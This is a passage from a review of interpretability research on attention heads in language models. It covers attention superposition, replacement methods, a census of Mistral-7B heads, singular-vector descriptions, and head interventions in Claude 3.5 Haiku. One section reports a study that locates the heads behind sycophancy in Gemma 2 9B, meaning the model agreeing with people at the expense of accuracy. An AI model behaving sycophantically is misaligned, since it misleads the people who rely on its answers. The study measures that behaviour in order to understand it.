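The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained others in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, the restricted transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features also attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens.

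Another experiment suggests that functions also span layers. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. They described all these results as preliminary, but said they had become more confident that attention superposition exists.

A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. Jermyn, Luger and Joshua Batson worked on both papers, and the two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of evidence. The transcoder results show that descriptions of a whole layer get shorter when features can use several heads. A confirmed example would be a particular behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when researchers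 look at several together.

Redundancy could also explain part of the transcoder result. If three heads all copy names, one unrestricted feature can cover all three, while the restricted version needs three features. Each head would still be easy to interpret alone. Consistent with this, Jermyn and colleagues found that their induction features relied mainly on several known induction heads.

Stronger evidence comes from a method that works on the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

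$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

One method splits a model's weights into pieces and trains them so that only a few are necessary on any one input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the model's output unchanged, even if the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads. One piece of the query weights responds to verbs such as "is", and together with a piece of the key weights it detects "it" followed by such a verb.

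These pieces have recognisable functions and don't follow the boundaries between heads. But the method doesn't confine each piece to one head, so the result doesn't rule out an equally good description that uses whole heads. The model is also tiny by current standards.

### Methods that replace heads with learned features

If heads are the wrong units, the most direct way to find better ones is to train a new attention layer, made of many very simple heads, to imitate the original. Jermyn and colleagues tried this and found some interpretable heads, including ones that perform induction, but the training was difficult and the results were messy. Three other methods have made more progress.

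| Method | Source of the attention pattern | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | None, because it sees only the layer's output | Why the heads attended where they did, and which source tokens a feature came from |
| Multi-token transcoder | Fixed mixtures of the model's own patterns | Why the heads attended where they did |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New query and key weights, shared by groups of features | What those query and key weights match, because they still combine many directions |

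The autoencoder is the easiest of the three to train, since it needs only one position at a time. But its features have no fixed connection to particular heads, because different heads can contribute to the same feature on different prompts. A multi-token transcoder shows both where a feature comes from and where it goes, so Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer it.

In all three methods, each feature has only one output direction. This should help with a head like the line-length one, whose behaviours could each become a separate feature. It works less well for copying, because copying "Sally" and copying "Potter" require different output vectors, so the methods would split what may be a single function into many features.

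Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural dividing line between narrow functions, which write in one direction, and broad ones such as copying. They grouped features that used the heads in similar proportions, expecting many small groups and a few large ones. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly, so there may be no typical number of directions that a function uses.

Explaining why heads attend where they do has proved harder than describing what information they move. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention scores from matched pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key. Simple pairs, with one direction on each side, reproduced the attention patterns accurately only when the researchers used too many of them. In almost every version, about a thousand pairs related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more pairs made no difference.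 The researchers suspect that real query and key features need more than one direction each.

### A census of 1,024 heads

The four heads in "HeadVis" were hand-picked, so they can't show how common polysemantic heads are. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 positions back, or to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The percentages below exclude the roughly 60% of all attention that went to attention sinks.

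By this measure, almost no head specialises. In the median head, only 23% of the remaining attention went to its main operation. Oskin classified 1 head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

These counts depend heavily on the categories. Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the current token, 22% to the previous one, 25% to tokens two to eight back, 15% to tokens a little further away, and the rest to distant tokens. The head counts as diffuse because no category gets more than a quarter of its attention. If all the nearby tokens were one category, that category would get 82% and the head would look specialised.

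| Categories | Nearly pure | Mixed | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve operations | 1 | 18 | 1,005 |
| The same, plus distant function words and punctuation | 1 | 91 | 932 |
| Broad families of operations | 191 | 159 | 674 |

When operations are grouped into broad families, the number of nearly pure heads rises from 1 to 191, all of them local. About two thirds of heads still combine local attention with attention to distant words. Oskin concludes that every head performs several operations at once, and that the nearly pure heads reported in earlier studies appear only when local operations are merged.

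However, the categories mostly describe distance and repetition. A head that always attended from a verb to its object would look diffuse, because the object may be one word away or ten. The answer-selection head would probably look diffuse too, although it may have just one function. A low score therefore shows that a head fits none of the twelve operations well, but it doesn't show that the head has many functions.

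The census also measures only the heads' attention, not their effect, because Oskin ablated no heads. It used novels, which would have given a head that works mainly on code little to act on.

Oskin's study also shows that heads can be useful without being pure. It tested a rule that finds the earlier occurrence of the current word that 16 selected heads attend to, then predicts the word that followed it. Adding this rule to a simple word-based predictor raised the predictor's agreement with Mistral-7B by about 1.6 percentage points, while the best rule that chose an occurrence from the text alone added just under 1 point. Thirteen of the 16 heads ranked at the top on both halves of the novels, so the selection was fairly stable. Most of the 16 were probably diffuse by the census's standard, since only 19 heads in the whole model weren't.

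### Names for heads

Researchers usually choose a task, find the heads that matter to it and name them after it. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this produces an ever-growing list of separate labels, which doesn't show how heads relate to one another and gives only one name to a head with several functions.

They propose describing a head by the singular vectors of its weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms, which for the QK circuit gives

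$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j = \sum_n \lambda_n\,(q_n \cdot x_i)(k_n \cdot x_j).$$

Each pair of $q_n$ and $k_n$ raises the attention score if the current position matches $q_n$ and the other position matches $k_n$. Each match is measured by a dot product, and the pair's contribution is the product of the two dot products and the singular value $\lambda_n$. If $\lambda_n$ is 5 and the dot products are 2 and 1, the pair adds 10 to the score before scaling.

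Cho and colleagues had a language model describe the top three left and right singular vectors for every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In head 25 of layer 11, one pair matches words about festivals with words for holidays and seasonal events. In one text, the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and this attention weakened when the researchers set the pair's singular value to zero. Other singular vectors of the same head concern locations, so calling it a "Halloween head" would be misleading.

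The test supports the description of that pair, but singular vectors aren't guaranteed to be meaningful units. For many of them, the description didn't predict their activity at all. Cho and colleagues also note that automatic methods can produce convincing descriptions of random directions, and that a singular vector may mix several features. They used the vectors to place heads in a continuous space, where neighbouring heads should behave alike. Heads that were closer together had more similar attention patterns, but the correlation was slight.

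Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a different problem when they looked for heads behind sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma 2 9B 948 social situations and told it to play someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They then ablated the 96 heads in six of the model's layers. For 26 heads, ablation changed the model's predictions at least 1.5 times as much in the warm role as in the other two. No head met this threshold for either of the other roles.

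Ablating ten top heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is spread widely. But a layer's output contains much that is unrelated to sycophancy, so these percentages don't show what share of the sycophancy depends on the ten heads.

Removing six selected heads together did only 17% to 24% as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so the heads must overlap. But in the warm role, removing two heads in layer 22 together did about 1.7 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An explanation that lists each head's separate effect would therefore overstate the combined effect of the six heads and understate that of the pair.

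Attention patterns were also a poor guide to which heads mattered. One head in layer 26 changed its attention pattern the most when the model played a sycophantic role, but removing it made almost no difference. A head in layer 30 had the effect most specific to sycophancy, yet it had not stood out on any of six measures based on attention patterns and output size.

### What single heads can predict

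The case for studying single heads is that they help researchers predict what an intervention will do. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. The researchers predicted that changing these heads would change the answer. Scaling the output of just one head was enough to flip the answer, although turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse.

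The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23. The function that Kamath and colleagues had identified using colours therefore also applied to arithmetic, at least in the heads' attention. A label based only on bananas would have been too narrow, but studying these heads was still useful.

Some heads also stay important across related tasks. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) ranks the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on translation. Nine of the top ten were among the 30 most important heads in all 56 combinations of source and target language. Someone who found these heads on one language pair could predict that they would matter for the others.

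Different methods of selecting heads can also agree. Adler and colleagues ranked heads by their deviation from average attention, without first choosing a task, and the heads that earlier studies had linked to in-context learning were concentrated near the top. This ranking also avoids part of the objection to naming heads, because it scores them on a continuous scale.

Such predictions can hold even if a head has several functions or several heads share one. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt they studied, and don't expect this to be their only role. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text, they had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads. They suspect that unaltered heads were compensating. When they froze the attention patterns of the unaltered heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the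 same result.
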